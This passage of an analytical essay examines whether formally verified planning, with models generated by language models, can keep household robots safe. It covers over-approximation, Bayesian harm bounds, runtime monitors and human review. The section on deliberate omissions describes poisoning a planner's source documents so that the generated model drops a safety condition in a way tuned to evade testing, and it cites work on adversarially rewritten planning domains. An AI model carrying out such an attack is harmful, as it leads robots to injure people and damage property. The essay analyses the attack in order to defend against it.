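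An incomplete specification defeats premise 2. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) presents a system in which software agents propose actions and a central program accepts only those that preserve stated rules. Suppose the budget is $100,000, and one agent proposes spending $45,000 and another $60,000. Either purchase fits the budget alone, but together they exceed it, so the central program refuses whichever comes second. Sterling proves that the rules hold whatever the agents propose, even if an attacker has manipulated the agents. The proof doesn't cover cases where the rules fail to express the real policy. If nobody wrote a rule about who may receive money, the system could pay a fraudulent invoice for $45,000 and log the decision accurately.

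Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can establish premise 1 for the physical world. Engineers proved that the Perseverance lander's onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails. Developers of self-driving cars likewise verify properties of the cars' internal models but don't prove that the cars won't crash.

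One reader replied to Dickson that some of the proposed guarantees are much narrower, such as a guarantee that nobody can log into a machine without the right credentials. That is a fair point, since it is easier to list what could happen with such a machine, as with chess, than in a kitchen. The disagreement is mainly about open environments like the kitchen, where such a list is hard to make.

### Whether a model can allow for what it leaves out

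The defenders accept that a world model is never a perfect copy of the world. They want a *sound over-approximation*, a model that allows everything that could really happen and possibly more. Such a model doesn't need to predict an exact temperature if it gives a correct upper limit, such as 50 degrees. It also doesn't need complete information about the starting state.

A permissive omission makes a planning model accept more plans, whereas a sound over-approximation makes the verifier accept fewer, because it allows more outcomes for each plan. In the kitchen example, an over-approximation might include a rule that setting any pan on any surface may scorch the surface. If the specification forbids scorching, the verifier rejects the plan until somebody shows that the pan is cold or the surface is heatproof.

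Classical PDDL doesn't work this way because of the frame assumption, which says that any fact an action doesn't mention stays the same. If we reversed that default and let every unmentioned fact change, no plan would pass, because even turning off the burner might scorch the counter. Someone would have to write down what each action leaves unchanged, which is the frame problem again, and any of those statements could be wrong.

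*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* cites a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. The robot learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and it still played well enough to beat most human players. The paper acknowledges that nobody has proved a limit on the error this simplification introduces. The robot is good evidence that a rough model can support skilful play, but not that it can support a guarantee. In a comment on the paper, one critic calls it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. That seems too sweeping for a machine whose limits engineers can measure, though nobody appears to have built a useful over-approximation of anything as varied as a family kitchen.

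Another reply is to give the system several theories of the world and let it be unsure which is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) proves a bound for this case. Each theory i starts with a prior probability, and data change it to P(i | data). With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every action:

P(harm | true theory) ≤ maxᵢ [P(i | data) × P(harm | theory i)] / (δ × prior of the true theory)

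A guardrail could block any action for which the right-hand side is too large. Suppose one theory about the kitchen, with a prior of 0.9, is that hot pans never damage a counter. Another, with a prior of 0.1, is that they always scorch laminate, and this one is true. With δ = 0.05, the denominator is 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.005. Before any data arrive, the bound for putting a hot pan on laminate is 0.1 / 0.005 = 20. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless as an estimate, but the guardrail would still block the action. The bound for putting the pan on the trivet is 0, so the guardrail would allow it.

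Without the second theory, the only theory left gives the counter no chance of being damaged, so the same calculation lets the robot burn it. The proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the true theory is among those considered. Modelling uncertainty therefore protects only against hazards that somebody has listed as possible, even if they think them unlikely. The lists of possible preconditions that Nguyen and colleagues gave their planner have the same limit.

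Another safeguard is to monitor the agent while it runs and have it switch to a more cautious controller if the observations stop matching the model's predictions. Monitoring is useful even when there is a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the model being right, and monitoring can show when it isn't. The critic who dismissed over-approximations approves of monitoring, but makes the weak objection that it is pointless for anyone who believes in the guarantee.

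Still, a monitor detects only differences that its sensors record, and the contaminated salad looks like any other. When harm is irreversible, the first mismatch may be the harm itself, as when a heat sensor responds to laminate that is already scorching. The defenders suggest checking, a few steps ahead, that a cautious controller could still bring the agent back to safety, but they calculate this from the model too.

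### Inspecting, correcting and reusing a model

The defenders also point out that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model lets people read those assumptions. People can improve such a model together and reuse it, which spreads the effort of building it over more uses.

There is good evidence that human inspection finds faults in planning models written by language models. It found them in the models that GPT-4 wrote for Guan and colleagues, and again in the larger case of DESPITE, where DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the code for the tasks. Automated checks passed 18,219 of these tasks, after planners found both a safe and an unsafe plan and a language model judged the danger logic complete. Human reviewers then rejected 32.6 percent of the tasks that had passed.

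Reviewers also rejected tasks for implausible settings or faulty logic, so those rejections don't measure omissions. More than half of the tasks based on social norms failed review, partly because it was hard to judge whether a norm for people should apply to robots. The tasks were also short, and nobody measured how many faults the reviewers missed. A fair test would remove a safety condition from some tasks without telling reviewers and count how often they noticed. Until someone runs this test, the evidence supports a modest version of the reply, which is that people who inspect generated models find many faults that automated checks miss.

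The evidence for automatic correction in *UniDomain* doesn't cover actions with too few preconditions. The system corrected every fault that the paper lists for the domains that failed at first. Syntax errors occurred in 48 percent of those domains, missing actions in 39 percent, contradictions within an action in 35 percent, and invalid test problems in 26 percent (a domain could have several). An action with too few preconditions fits none of these categories. It would let the test problems run, so the domain might never count as a failure.

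Once somebody finds an omission, an explicit model has an advantage because one correction benefits every later plan that uses the same file. But if a language model writes a new file for the next task, the omission can come back, as the variation between attempts in the PRISM study suggests.

Reusing a model also spreads omissions that nobody has found. If a fleet of robots shares one kitchen model and carries out 10,000 tasks a day, and the missing heat condition causes a burned counter in one task in a thousand, the robots burn about ten counters a day. If a correction takes a week to arrive, they burn about 70. A model that was adequate in the homes where people inspected it can also become unsafe in homes with different counters, pans or customs.

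### Omissions made on purpose

The omissions described so far were accidental, but an attacker could cause one deliberately by controlling part of the text from which a language model writes the planning model. The text might be an equipment manual, a supplier's instructions or a shared description of a workplace. If it leaves out a condition or wrongly describes a hazardous step as routine, the language model can translate it accurately and still produce an unsafe planning model. The attacker needs no access to the planner, which will still return plans that are valid under that model.

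A deliberate omission would differ from an accidental one in two ways. An attacker who knows how people test the model can omit a condition that seldom matters in tests but often matters in use, so the earlier formula for the chance of missing an omission would make the model seem safer than it is. And a reader looking for suspicious instructions may find none, because the harm comes from a missing condition.

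A search found no published tests of this attack. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) notes in general terms that attackers can manipulate task specifications so that a planner breaks a task into unsafe steps. The closest experiment is in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026), which automatically rewrites planning domains so that language models plan much worse with them. An attacker has to train the rewriting program on a language model with open internals, but can then use it against other models without access to their internals. Every task was fully specified, so the experiments measure whether the plans work, not whether a hidden omission makes them dangerous.

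Rewording of this kind targets a language model's interpretation of names. It would have little effect on a classical planner, which ignores what names mean. A deleted precondition would affect the classical planner more. A language model that plans directly might still infer that a hot pan needs a heatproof surface, while a classical planner uses only what is in the file.

The obvious defence is to avoid depending on a single source. A team can keep earlier versions of each document and look for deletions, or have someone write the safety constraints from different material. Sterling's design would help, because its stated rules hold even if an attacker controls what the agents propose, but not if the rules came from the same altered text. It is unknown how well any of this works against a deliberate omission.

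### Generated models and direct planning

If generated planning models can omit dangers, a developer might prefer to let a language model plan directly. DESPITE gives some support for this. GPT-5 still planned safely on 81 percent of the difficult tasks when its files contained no danger conditions, because it could infer from `child_near(table)` that a knife shouldn't lie there. A classical planner can't make this inference from the same file.

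The comparison is unfair to the generated model in one respect. The language model that infers the danger while planning could also have written it into the file, and the planner would then account for it in every plan. DESPITE and SIMMER both suggest that this can work. When Zhang and colleagues explicitly asked DeepSeek V3.1 for dangers while building DESPITE, it wrote formal conditions for thousands of tasks that passed human review. In SIMMER, latent failures fell when the prompt included hazard checks. A developer could reasonably ask for the dangers first and then the preconditions.

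A language model can leave out the same conditions when it writes a formal problem as when it plans directly. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) compares direct planning with generated input for a constraint solver, in a simulated kitchen called Robotouille. Both left out the robot's physical state. The plans began by picking something up without establishing that the robot's hand was empty, or by using a table that the robot hadn't moved to, so the simulator rejected the first step. When the language model wrote PDDL instead, it tried to include these conditions but usually assigned objects to the wrong stations. All of these failures are immediate, and a simulator can catch them.

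A classical planner will repeat a harmful shortcut until someone corrects the file, whereas a language model that plans directly may avoid the danger one day and overlook it the next, and correcting one of its plans doesn't correct later ones. The planner's repeated error is easier to trace and stop. But that helps little when the danger can kill someone the first time. In that case, the planner's reliability is useful only if the file already describes the danger.

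A developer can combine them by having a language model review each plan before the robot acts, as the critic in PDDLCoder did. The reviewer should preferably be a different model from the one that wrote the file, because otherwise the two reviews would tend to miss the same things.

No published comparison seems to have measured whether a language model causes less harm when it plans directly or when it writes a planning model for a classical planner, but DESPITE has most of what such a comparison would need. Researchers could give a language model a description of each task in words and have it write a plan. They could then have it write two planning models from the same description, one with a request to list the dangers and one without, and run a classical planner on both. After matching the names of the generated actions to those in the benchmark, they could score all the plans with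 the program that counts dangers.
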